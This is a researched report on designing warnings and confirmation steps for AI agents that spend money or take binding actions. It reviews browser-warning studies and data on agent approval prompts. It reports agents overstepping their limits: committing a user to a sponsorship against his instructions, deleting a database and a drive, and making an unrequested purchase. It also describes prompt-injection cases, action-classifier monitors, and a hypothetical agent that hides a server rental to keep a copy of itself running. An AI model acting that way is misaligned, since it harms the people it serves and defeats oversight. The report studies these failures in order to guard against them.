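# Designing warnings and confirmation steps for AI agents that move money, sign contracts or take other consequential actions

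## Why an agent should sometimes stop and ask

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, often many in a row. People and firms now let agents buy goods, send messages and negotiate terms for them, and a mistake can cost money or commit someone to a deal. The usual safeguard is to involve a person. The agent may show a warning, which tells the person of a danger and may or may not ask for a decision. Or it may ask for confirmation and wait until the person approves or refuses a stated action. Web browsers and banks used both long before agents existed, but an agent can propose dozens of actions in the time a person needs to think about one, and it often works while the person is elsewhere.

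The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes an agent that committed its user to a payment while he slept. In January 2026 Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny San Francisco startup, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of politicians and company heads in Davos, Switzerland. Before going to bed, he asked an agent to arrange it. Overnight the agent searched the internet for people connected with the event, texted them and tried to negotiate a speaking slot, or at least coffee with people Heyneman would like to meet. It succeeded after a long conversation with a businessman in Switzerland, but it also agreed, against Heyneman's instructions, to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 just to attend.

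In *Acting with AI*, a legal analysis of harm done through agents, Yao (2026) concludes, as most people would, that Heyneman had authorised the agent to arrange access to Davos but had not authorised a five-figure payment for it. Yao concedes that a request for broad outreach can be interpreted in more than one way as to what the user allowed, which is partly why liability in such a case is open to argument.

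Andrew Lee, who runs Shortwave, the company that built Heyneman's agent, advised letting an agent draft any number of emails but never send one without checking with the user first. That would probably have prevented the sponsorship. It would also have delayed every message until morning, when Heyneman had made the request at bedtime so that the work would continue overnight.

### How an agent works, and where a check can sit

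An agent is a language model running in a loop. In Yao's description, the user states a goal and the agent breaks it into subgoals. The agent then picks a tool, such as a web search, a messaging account or a payment form, and calls it. It uses the result to choose the next call, revising the subgoals as it goes. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight to next week's conference may hear nothing until the agent has searched several airlines, compared prices, entered the card details and finished the booking.

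The model only produces text. The surrounding software acts on that text by carrying out tool calls, so the natural place for a confirmation is just before a call. By then the action has a definite recipient and amount, and nobody has lost anything yet.

Some systems instead ask the user to approve a plan before work starts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of Devin, a coding agent with one checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished code. This replaces many prompts with one or two, but the user approves the plan before seeing what comes up during the work. A plan for Davos would presumably have said something like "contact people near the event and negotiate a slot", and Heyneman would have approved it, because the sponsorship came up only later, in the negotiation.

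A check can also follow the tool call. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a mode that scans whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or a file, before the agent reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the software adds a warning to the agent's input for the model to read, which the user need not see.

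### Five safeguards

Designers can mean at least five different things by "warning". These are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing, as Heyneman did from bedtime until morning.

| Safeguard | What it does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | Reports an action in a message that the person can leave unread | The action goes ahead |
| Confirmation | Holds the action until the person approves or refuses | The action waits |
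| Preview | Shows the effect in advance, such as the final price or the text of the email | A preview alone stops nothing; it needs a confirmation behind it |
| Undo period | Gives the person a set time in which to reverse or cancel the action | The action stands when the time runs out |
| Outright block | Refuses the action, with no option to approve it on the spot | The action does not happen |

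An undo period interrupts nobody, but it works only if the action can be reversed. Someone who sends an agreement cannot simply take it back. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 documented incidents with AI systems by how the interaction between person and agent broke down. In one incident, Google's Antigravity agent set out to clear a single project's temporary files but deleted the user's entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

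Blocks are easy to confuse with instructions, which an agent can break. A spending cap that a payment network enforces is a block. A line in the instructions telling the agent to spend nothing is only what Wang, Zhu and colleagues call "a request the agent weighs against others". Their example is Replit's coding agent, which deleted a company founder's live database despite an explicit order to change nothing. Heyneman's instructions were also only a request, and the agent broke them.

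A confirmation step works only if someone is there to answer. Claude Code's automatic mode stops and asks the user after three refused actions in a row or twenty in a session. When the program runs without a screen on which to ask, it shuts the agent down instead. An agent that books travel could hold only the doubtful step and carry on with the rest, though a seller's offer may expire in the meantime.

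### Why agents take actions that nobody wanted

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. They matter when designing a confirmation step because each leaves different evidence for the person to notice.

The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal and tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart for about $31 instead of listing options. Wang, Zhu and colleagues include this incident in their collection. The three past incidents that Anthropic cites from its internal log were all of this kind. A confirmation step should work well here, because a person who wanted a price comparison will recognise that they never asked for a purchase.

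Honest mistakes are harder to spot. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines a user who asks for a family holiday within a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer in which the airline's agent drops the checked bags without mentioning it. The user's permission covers every payment, and every seller delivers what the agent ordered. The user would have approved a prompt showing only the airline's name and the price, because the error is in the dates.

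Another risk is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that the agent reads. In the closest case involving money in the incident collection, an attacker reached a trading agent's dashboard and used deceptive prompts to make it move funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until 55.5 ether, about $106,200, had left the wallet. This attacker used the control panel rather than a planted web page, but in both cases the agent ends up working for the wrong person. The agent's own account of what it is doing is therefore weak evidence. Anthropic uses an action classifier, a model that judges each proposed action before it runs, and withholds the agent's explanations from it so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. A person reading a confirmation written by the agent does not have this protection.

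The last reason for an agent to stop and ask is that the model might be pursuing a goal of its own. In its description of the automatic mode, Anthropic wrote that it tests every model for this but did not see it in practice, so the example here is hypothetical. An agent with a company card rents a server, records the cost as routine hosting and uses the server to keep a copy of itself running. A confirmation step would help only if the person approving the rental asked what the server was for.

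### What makes an action consequential

An agent doesn't need approval for a web search, but it should stop and ask before an action that is hard to undo, costs significant money, binds someone legally or affects third parties. Any one of these is enough. Yao uses almost the same list to decide when an agent should describe what it is about to do and wait for approval.

Actions meet some of these conditions but not others more often than one might expect. While exploring what a booking system would let it do, one agent in the incident collection removed another member from a waitlist. No money changed hands, but the agent could not restore the place, and the person who lost it had no connection with the agent or its user. The $31 egg purchase is the opposite case, a real payment that many people would consider minor. In Davos, the agent's message of agreement cost nothing to send but was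 consequential because of its content.

This is a problem for existing approval prompts, which tend to be based on the type of tool. Yao observes that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, another coding agent, ask about technical matters such as running commands or reaching the network. Whether they also stop before making a large payment or publishing a factual claim about someone is, Yao notes, a separate question. The message that opened the conversation with the businessman and the message that accepted the sponsorship were the same action if judged only by the tool used.

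### How common the prompts are, and what weakens them

Wang, Li and Tian examined the public documentation of 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, including coding, computer-use and enterprise platforms. Fifteen ask for approval while the agent is running, sixteen let someone limit what the agent can access, and fourteen accept written rules. Wang, Li and Tian conclude that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. That slightly overstates the case, because Claude Code's automatic mode uses a classifier instead of a person to approve many actions, though fixed rules still apply around it and the user remains the last resort.

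The prompts often give people little information. ChatGPT's custom actions and the default mode of the agent Manus essentially ask "Allow this action?" without context. By default, Claude Code shows the raw command, which few people other than programmers can judge. Richer displays, such as a before-and-after view of a changed file, accompany file edits and plans, and the survey found them to be uncommon.

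Consumer agents are now getting the same controls along with a payment card. In June 2026 Visa and OpenAI announced that agents inside ChatGPT would be able to pay, in principle, at any of the more than 175 million merchant locations that accept Visa. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* gives the examples of buying headphones under $150 and reordering paper towels. Users would set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that the aim is for agents eventually to complete transactions without a manual checkout every time. Mastercard plans something similar for businesses, and Fortune (2026) describes a coffee shop that authorises an agent to buy web and advertising services for a launch. Some people already go further on their own. One engineer in the New York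 Times report lets an agent pay parking tickets and text friends, colleagues and restaurants.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026, it still required human approval for every purchase. Wagman thinks this safeguard will not last and should not, because an agent that needs approval for each purchase is merely "a faster checkout button". Wagman would have users state in advance when the agent should ask, for instance "nothing nonrefundable without asking me".

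A confirmation protects people only if they read it, and each additional confirmation makes them less likely to do so. Wang, Li and Tian note that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of the prompts they see. This does not by itself prove carelessness, since most of what a coding agent proposes is presumably what the user wanted. But Anthropic also describes approval fatigue, in which people approve prompts without examining them because there are so many. One cause is habituation, in which people respond less to a message after seeing it many times.

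The chance that a confirmation stops a harmful action is roughly the chance that the prompt appears for that action, times the chance that the person examines it, times the chance that it shows enough to reveal the harm. In an invented example that leaves the third factor aside, a system that asks about everything always prompts for the harmful action, but if its user has come to examine only one prompt in ten, it stops at most 10% of the harm. A system that asks rarely might fail to prompt for a fifth of the harmful actions and still stop up to 40% of the harm if its user examines half of the prompts.

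If Heyneman's agent had needed to send sixty messages that night, Lee's rule would have left him sixty drafts to review in the morning, fifty-nine of them harmless and one about the sponsorship. A rule that held back only messages committing him to pay would have left him one draft, but software would have had to recognise that message while he slept.

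## What phishing and certificate warning studies found

Web browsers have warned people before risky steps for about twenty years, and researchers have recorded tens of millions of responses to those warnings. Nobody has comparable evidence on prompts from AI agents, so most of what designers know about confirmations comes from browsers. Nearly all of the browser evidence concerns phishing and certificate warnings.

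Phishing pages imitate a bank, a shop or another trusted site to steal passwords. A browser shows a phishing warning when someone opens a page whose address is on a list of known fraudulent sites. Chrome and Firefox both use Google's list, Safe Browsing. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes the list's rate of false alarms as low enough to ignore.

A certificate warning concerns the browser's connection to a site. A site that encrypts its traffic presents a certificate, a digital document used to verify the site's identity. If the certificate fails the browser's check, someone on the network may be impersonating the site to read or alter the traffic. Such attacks do happen. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) mentions an alleged attack by Syria's telecom ministry on Facebook users, and attacks in China on users of Google and the code-sharing site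 GitHub. (SSL is the older name for the encryption involved.) Usually, though, the cause is not an attack. Felt's slides on the same work list wrong computer clocks, Wi-Fi login pages, antivirus software and the networks of schools and employers. The browser usually cannot tell these from an attack, so it warns about all of them.

### Active and passive warnings

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, tested whether phishing warnings protect people. They told 60 participants in Pittsburgh that the study was about online shopping. Each participant bought a box of paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from an eBay seller, using their own email account and credit card. After each purchase, while the participant filled in a questionnaire, the experimenter sent a phishing email that appeared to come from the shop. The Amazon version threatened to cancel the order unless the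 recipient followed a link. Participants were expecting news of an order when the emails arrived, and 58 of the 60 followed at least one link.

What happened next depended on the browser.

| Warning | People | Followed a phishing link | Submitted details to a phishing site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, active | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, active | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 10 | 9 |
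| None | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The passive warning was a small box that people could only dismiss. It could take five seconds to appear, and by then people were often typing, so their keystrokes closed it. Six of the ten people missed it this way at least once. In this small group, it did no better than no warning.

The two active warnings had very different results, although both covered or dimmed the page and offered a choice between leaving and continuing. Egelman and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. Half of the people in the Internet Explorer group said they had seen the warning before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. Internet Explorer used a similar page for certificate errors, and people seem to have mistaken the serious warning for the routine one. "Oh, I always ignore those," one of them said. People who recognised a warning were less likely to read it through (a correlation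 of −0.31, where 0 means no relation and −1 or 1 a perfect one) and more likely to ignore it (0.51). However, people used the browser they already had at home, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the people who choose each browser.

Some people stayed safe without understanding the warning. Two closed the Internet Explorer warning unread, went back to the email and clicked the link again, four or five times, before deciding that the website was broken. They were safe because closing the window happened to be the safe action. Nearly a third of those who left the phishing sites still thought that the emails were genuine and that their orders would be cancelled. An agent's confirmation step can protect people in the same way if closing it counts as a refusal.

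Two others trusted the warning but carried on because they thought it was not very severe. One reasoned that if the browser still offered to open the site, it "couldn't be that bad". That is a reason to block the worst actions outright, since asking users to confirm an action implies that it could be sensible to approve it.

### Certificate warnings in the laboratory

Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009), in *Crying Wolf*, showed certificate warnings to 100 people who were looking up information on their own bank's website and a university library's. In Firefox 2, the click-through rate was 90% at the bank and 95% at the library. In Internet Explorer 7, it was 90% and 100%. Firefox 3's new warning was harder to get past, and the rates fell to 55% and 60%. Some participants found that warning so complicated that they asked to switch browsers.

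Participants should have stopped at the warning on the bank's site. A bank password gives access to money, and banks seldom make mistakes with their certificates, so a warning there is more likely to mean an attack. Yet the share of participants who stopped differed by only five to ten percentage points between sites. Some participants wrongly reasoned that an attack was less likely at a bank because banks are careful about security.

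People also described themselves as more cautious than this. In Sunshine and colleagues' online survey of 409 other people, fewer than half said they would continue to the site.

The laboratory setting probably raised click-through rates. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues later repeated the experiment and found rates of 80% in Firefox 3.5 and 72% in Internet Explorer 7. More than 40% of their participants said the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

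### Twenty-five million real warnings

Akhawe and Felt studied how people responded to browser warnings at home and at work rather than in a laboratory. In the spring and early summer of 2013, they recorded 25,405,944 warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share usage data. The table gives the click-through rates, including those for malware warnings, which use the Safe Browsing list to flag sites that spread harmful software.

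| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people obeyed five of the six warnings, contrary to the common belief among security specialists that users ignore all warnings. People ignored the sixth, Chrome's certificate warning, about as often as one would expect from the laboratory studies.

Part of the gap in click-through rates between the two browsers' certificate warnings comes from how the browsers count. Firefox remembered a person's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again at every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times. For the same behaviour, Firefox would record two warnings and a click-through rate of 50%, while Chrome would record ten warnings and a rate of 90%. Chrome also did not let people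 bypass the warning on some important sites, such as Google and PayPal, so its figures left out cautious decisions there. That could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, by Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, tested changes to the warning's images, extra steps and style. The Chrome team estimated that design explained between a third and a half of the gap in how often Chrome and Firefox users obeyed warnings. When the team briefly showed Chrome users a version of Firefox's warning, the share who obeyed it rose from about 30% to 44%.

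Requiring more clicks seems to have stopped relatively few people. Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning and Chrome one, but about 85% of the people who reached Firefox's final dialog went through with it. For malware and phishing warnings, Chrome required an extra click, yet a larger share of its users clicked through. Akhawe and Felt suspect that people decide once, when the warning appears, and then click as often as they have to.

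Chrome named the fault in the main text of its certificate warning. In the same data, its users clicked through 82% of warnings about an untrusted issuer but only 57% of those about an expired certificate. Firefox named the fault in its final dialog, where it made little difference. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of certificate warnings, and no Firefox user in the sample opened "Technical Details". If an agent's confirmation puts the recipient or the cancellation terms behind a similar link, almost everyone will decide without seeing them.

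Technical skill didn't make people more careful. Linux users, who tend to know more about computers, clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users, even though Linux doesn't protect against fake login pages. In the Pittsburgh study, Internet Explorer users with more technical experience were also more likely to ignore the warnings. Many users of coding agents are programmers, but designers should not count on their expertise to make up for a poor confirmation prompt.

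### Why false alarms destroy credibility

People obeyed warnings that were nearly always right much more often than warnings that were usually wrong. It is hard to build a warning that is nearly always right because, when real threats are rare, even an accurate detector can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

Suppose that attackers intercept one connection in 100,000 and that the browser catches every attack. Suppose also that one connection in 1,000 fails the certificate check for a harmless reason. These figures are invented, but the structure is realistic. In a million connections the browser will warn about 10 attacks and about 1,000 harmless faults, so the share of warnings that are true is

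10 ÷ (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1%.

In general, if *b* is the base rate of attacks, *d* the share of attacks that the system detects and *f* the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags, then

share of true warnings = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The browser in this example classifies 99.9% of connections correctly, but 99 of every 100 warnings are false. Felt and colleagues found that most Chrome users see at most one certificate warning a month. At one a month, a person would encounter a real attack about once in eight years, after correctly clicking through roughly a hundred false alarms.

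Detection is already perfect in this example, so only a lower *f* can raise the share of warnings that are true. If harmless faults become ten times rarer, 9% of warnings are true, and if they become a hundred times rarer, half are. The same holds for a model that screens an agent's actions. Most of what agents propose is harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate will subject the person to many pointless questions.

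Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally, because the advice burdens them more than the attacks do. Suppose that an attack hits 1% of users in a year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up. The average loss is then six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Any precaution that takes longer than that wastes more time than it saves. The argument seemed especially strong for certificate warnings, since practically all the ones people saw were false alarms.

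On those figures, though, someone who sees one warning a month would be justified in spending 30 seconds on each. People actually spend much less. Among Chrome users who clicked through a certificate warning, 47% had decided within 1.5 seconds. The larger loss comes from obeying a false alarm and giving up the page one wanted. The average also hides large differences in what people stand to lose. Felt and colleagues point out that ignoring a certificate warning may lead to a fraudulent card payment for one person and to prison for another. The low click-through rates for phishing and malware warnings suggest that people do respond when a warning is usually right. Herley's argument is therefore a good one against frequent, unreliable warnings, but much weaker against rare, accurate ones. It is weaker still where a single approval can commit someone to 24,000 francs, as it did in effect in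 the Davos case.

Browser makers have since tried to ask less often. Google announced in October 2025 that Chrome would, from October 2026, ask for permission before opening an unencrypted public website. It planned to ask on the first visit, but not repeatedly for sites the person visits regularly. Ten years earlier this prompt would have appeared constantly, but by 2025 well over 90% of the pages people opened in Chrome were encrypted, so it could be rare.

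### A redesign that people obeyed without understanding

After the 2013 results, Google rewrote Chrome's certificate warning. Felt and colleagues wanted people to understand the danger or, failing that, to take the safe option. The old text described a certificate whose issuer was "not trusted by your computer's operating system". The new warning was titled "Your connection is not private" and had a single sentence about attackers who might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit cards. By a standard readability formula, the reading level fell from eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh grade.

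The new warning also changed the layout. The two choices had looked equally important, but now the way back to safety was a bright blue button, and the link to proceed appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this opinionated design, because the layout makes the recommended choice obvious even to someone who doesn't read the text.

The researchers tested four versions of the warning on users of Chrome's pre-release editions in the summer of 2014, showing each version between 4,000 and 4,700 times. They measured adherence, the share of warnings that people obey, which equals 100% minus the click-through rate.

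| Wording | Layout | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new wording alone raised adherence by 1.2 percentage points, and the new layout raised it by another 26. When Google released the grey version to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty was probably not the main cause.

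Chrome's new warning text barely improved understanding. Felt and colleagues tested the text of five warnings, without their layouts, on people who had to answer one survey question to reach a web page. One question asked what might happen if they ignored the error while checking their email. The two possible answers were that a hacker might read the email or that the computer might get malware. With the old Chrome text 38% chose correctly, and with the new text 49% did, about the same as random guessing. When asked which information would be at risk on Facebook or at a bank, most people chose "All of the above", although only the data on that one site was exposed. The warning's wording made no reliable difference to this.

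A certificate warning can work even if people don't understand it, because leaving the page is nearly always safe and usually only a minor inconvenience. But Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings were about real attacks, so some of the gain must have come from people abandoning harmless pages. Needless refusals are a bigger problem when an agent asks for confirmation. If the layout pushes people towards refusing, they may refuse a rent payment as well as a fraudulent one. The unsafe approval rate (the share of harmful proposals that people approve) would fall, but so would the legitimate approval rate (the share of harmless proposals that people approve). The experiment provides no evidence that a bright button helps people tell harmful proposals from harmless ones.

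### Habituation

Habituation can carry over to a message that people have never seen before if it looks like one they know well. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People consented more readily the more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, which most of them had accepted many times when installing programs. Polite wording and buttons that made the choice look voluntary reduced consent. Böhme and Köpsell conclude that years of licence agreements had trained people to accept blindly. People will presumably do the same if an agent presents a contract for approval in the style of terms and conditions.

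In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) explain that people pay less attention to repeated warnings because of an unconscious comparison. The brain forms a model of a warning the first time someone sees it. When something similar appears, the brain compares it with the model and, if they match, relies on the model and pays less attention to the screen. After a break from the warnings, the model fades and some of the response returns.

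Several earlier experiments in their review fit this account. In one, people saw the same dialog repeatedly in quick succession, and only 14% noticed at once when its contents changed. In another, showing a dialog more often cut to a third the share of people who noticed such a change. An agent that asks its user to approve twenty harmless transfers and then one to a stranger creates much the same conditions.

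In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues showed people repeated warnings in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further viewings.

People ordinarily see warnings days or weeks apart rather than in a single scanner session, so Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned people over a five-day working week while tracking their eye movements. Attention recovered partly overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. Someone who approves an agent's requests all day will therefore not fully regain their attention by the next morning.

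As a remedy, they also tested polymorphic warnings, which keep changing in appearance. From twelve variations in an earlier study, they chose the four that had held attention best: a symbol such as an exclamation mark, a red background, a jiggling movement and a zoom effect. People's attention to warnings that varied in these ways declined much more slowly. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) had also found this advantage, which lasted through all five days of an experiment.

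Brain activity is only an indirect measure of whether people heed a warning, since someone can pay close attention to one and still click through it. The second experiment in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* measured behaviour. For three weeks, people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. Adherence fell substantially among those who always saw the same design. It fell much more slowly among those who saw a changing design, and was still high at the end. The university's announcement of the results, *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018), gives the benefit as "20 percent more of the time".

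Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón had found something similar in 2007, when people ignored risky warnings less often after the buttons were moved around at random. But people use most products for longer than three weeks, and they may get used to the variation too. Changing a confirmation's appearance gives people another chance to notice that the transfer is going to a stranger, but only if the confirmation includes that information.

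In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues argue that people who have learned to ignore everyday notifications may carry the habit over to security warnings that look similar. This probably happened to the people who mistook Internet Explorer's phishing warning for a certificate error. If this is right, an agent's frequent progress messages could make people more likely to ignore its payment confirmations, even if those are rare.

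### How much of the problem is habituation?

The largest study of people's own reasons for obeying or ignoring warnings, however, found no single dominant failure. For *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, Reeder, Malkin, Egelman and colleagues (2018) questioned more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just after they had seen a real warning. The users gave many reasons, which depended on the situation. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect a dominant failure, such as habituation.

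Self-reports are a poor way to detect habituation, because someone who clicks without thinking may still give a sensible reason afterwards. I still expect both results to be roughly right for the warnings they concern.

Most browser users see a certificate warning once a month at most, which leaves time to forget the last one. In the scanner studies, participants saw repeated warnings within minutes. A coding agent that asks for approval dozens of times in an afternoon is much closer to that frequency, so its designer has more reason to worry about habituation than a browser maker does.

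### Interrupting at the wrong moment

A person can also miss a warning because their mind is on something else. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues tested this in *More Harm Than Good?* (2016), working with engineers from the Chrome team. People are bad at doing two demanding tasks at once, so they give little thought to a message that interrupts one. When a security message appeared as people were about to close a web page, 74% disregarded it. The figure was 79% during a video and 87% while people were copying a confirmation code. People responded better when the message waited for a natural break, such as the end of the video or the time a page takes to load.

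An agent can often wait for a break in the user's activity more easily than a browser can. A browser has to warn before the page opens, but an agent ordering paper towels can hold the order until its user has finished typing. Waiting is harder when an offer is about to expire, which is also when a fraudster would want a quick answer.

### Findings that a designer can use

The grades below are for the finding in browsers and similar software. None of these studies tested an agent.

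| Finding | Evidence | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that holds the action protects people better than a notice they can miss | Strong | The laboratory groups were small, but the difference was large, and most active warnings also did well in the field |
| People heed warnings that are rarely wrong more than warnings that are often wrong | Strong | The pattern runs through millions of real decisions, though the warnings also differed in other ways |
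| Layout changes decisions more than wording does | Strong | A controlled experiment found it, and the gain lasted for months after release |
| Hardly anyone opens a link to further details | Strong | Direct counts in two browsers agree |
| Repetition reduces attention | Strong | Brain scans, eye tracking and a field experiment agree |
| Simpler wording improves understanding | Weak | It helped with one question out of several, and only up to the level of chance |
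| Varying the appearance keeps people attentive | Weak | Most of the evidence comes from one research group, and the longest test lasted three weeks |
| Waiting for a pause in the person's work improves the response | Weak | The effect was large, but it rests on one team's experiments with low stakes |

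## How people respond to approval prompts from AI agents

Since late 2025, several research teams have watched people supervise AI agents. The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code. In August 2026, Anthropic made Claude Code's automatic mode the default for individual subscribers and teams. In this mode, a classifier checks most actions instead of the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the evidence behind the change.

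Claude Code users approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw, compared with 93% in Anthropic's earlier account. But they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click by reflex, though the figure alone cannot prove it. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence. A plan comes up once or twice in a task, usually in ordinary language, and concerns what the user wants done, while a permission prompt can come up dozens of times and often shows only a command. But users also ask for changes by rejecting a plan, so many of those rejections probably had nothing to do with safety.

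Some users may also approve a command because they intend to check the result later. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who oversaw agents by setting limits before a run, planning the work with the agent, watching it run and reviewing its output. Leaving the check until later can be sensible for code, because the review can catch a bad edit before anyone releases it, but if the agent has paid a fraudster, the money is gone by then.

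### People who switch the prompts off

Many Claude Code users have turned off some of the approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Five per cent of users allowed every command. Another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

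*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports similar habits in a small group of 16 participants. Thirteen said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. In the ordinary prompt the researchers used for comparison, "Always Allow" covered everything the tool could do. If a payment tool worked that way, someone who clicked "Always Allow" on a $9 order would also approve a later $900 order.

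Approval prompts work less well when people cannot interpret them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems that agents caused with files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. In one case, the agent asked to run a setup script that looked routine, and the prompt did not show the user what code the script contained.

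### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research vendor, did coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

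The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the rest of the table can be calculated.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If these testers had reviewed everything that the classifier let through, they would have stopped six more commands and missed 110.

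Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct sign so far of approval fatigue with an agent, although people who get through more than 50 prompts may be hastier to begin with. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

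There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to payments. Anthropic makes the product and was arguing for a change to it. The testers didn't own the code at risk and worked in a test environment, where a destructive command would have done them no harm. Laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same weakness. The commands also concerned software, and it takes much more knowledge to see that a shell command will wipe a database than to see that a payment of €4,000 is too large.

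The experiment also measured only one kind of mistake, approving unsafe commands. The unsafe approval rate was 86% for the testers and 11% for the classifier, but Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. The low rate alone therefore doesn't show that the classifier is useful, since even one that blocked every command would have had an unsafe approval rate of 0%.

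The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes were equally low at the start and end of a session. Designers should expect a similar decline in any product that prompts users this often, whatever the starting level.

### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic's other comparison uses real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested. In automatic mode the figure was 2.4%, and there was a gap at every severity level.

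Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so automatic mode's rate would look lower if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode, even with no difference in safety. The ratio itself therefore deserves little weight, though the comparison does make it hard to argue that manual approval was safer for ordinary coding.

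Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People presumably review more carefully when they know the stakes are high. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 70.1% of survey respondents said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky. Browser users, however, were less careful than they said they were.

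### Warnings about an agent that someone has tampered with

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested what people notice when an attacker has made their AI agent work against them. They built HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace with nine tasks, and gave each of 303 participants three of the tasks. In one task, a hidden note in a job applicant's CV changed how the agent ranked the candidates. In another, the agent inflated a travel company's price so that a rival would look cheaper.

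Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable.

| Warning | How it appeared | Noticed something |
|---|---|---|
| Static | One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| Persistent | An icon and a short warning with every reply | 20.0% |
| Interrupting | A dialog that stopped work at a suspicious reply until the person acknowledged it | 25.0% |

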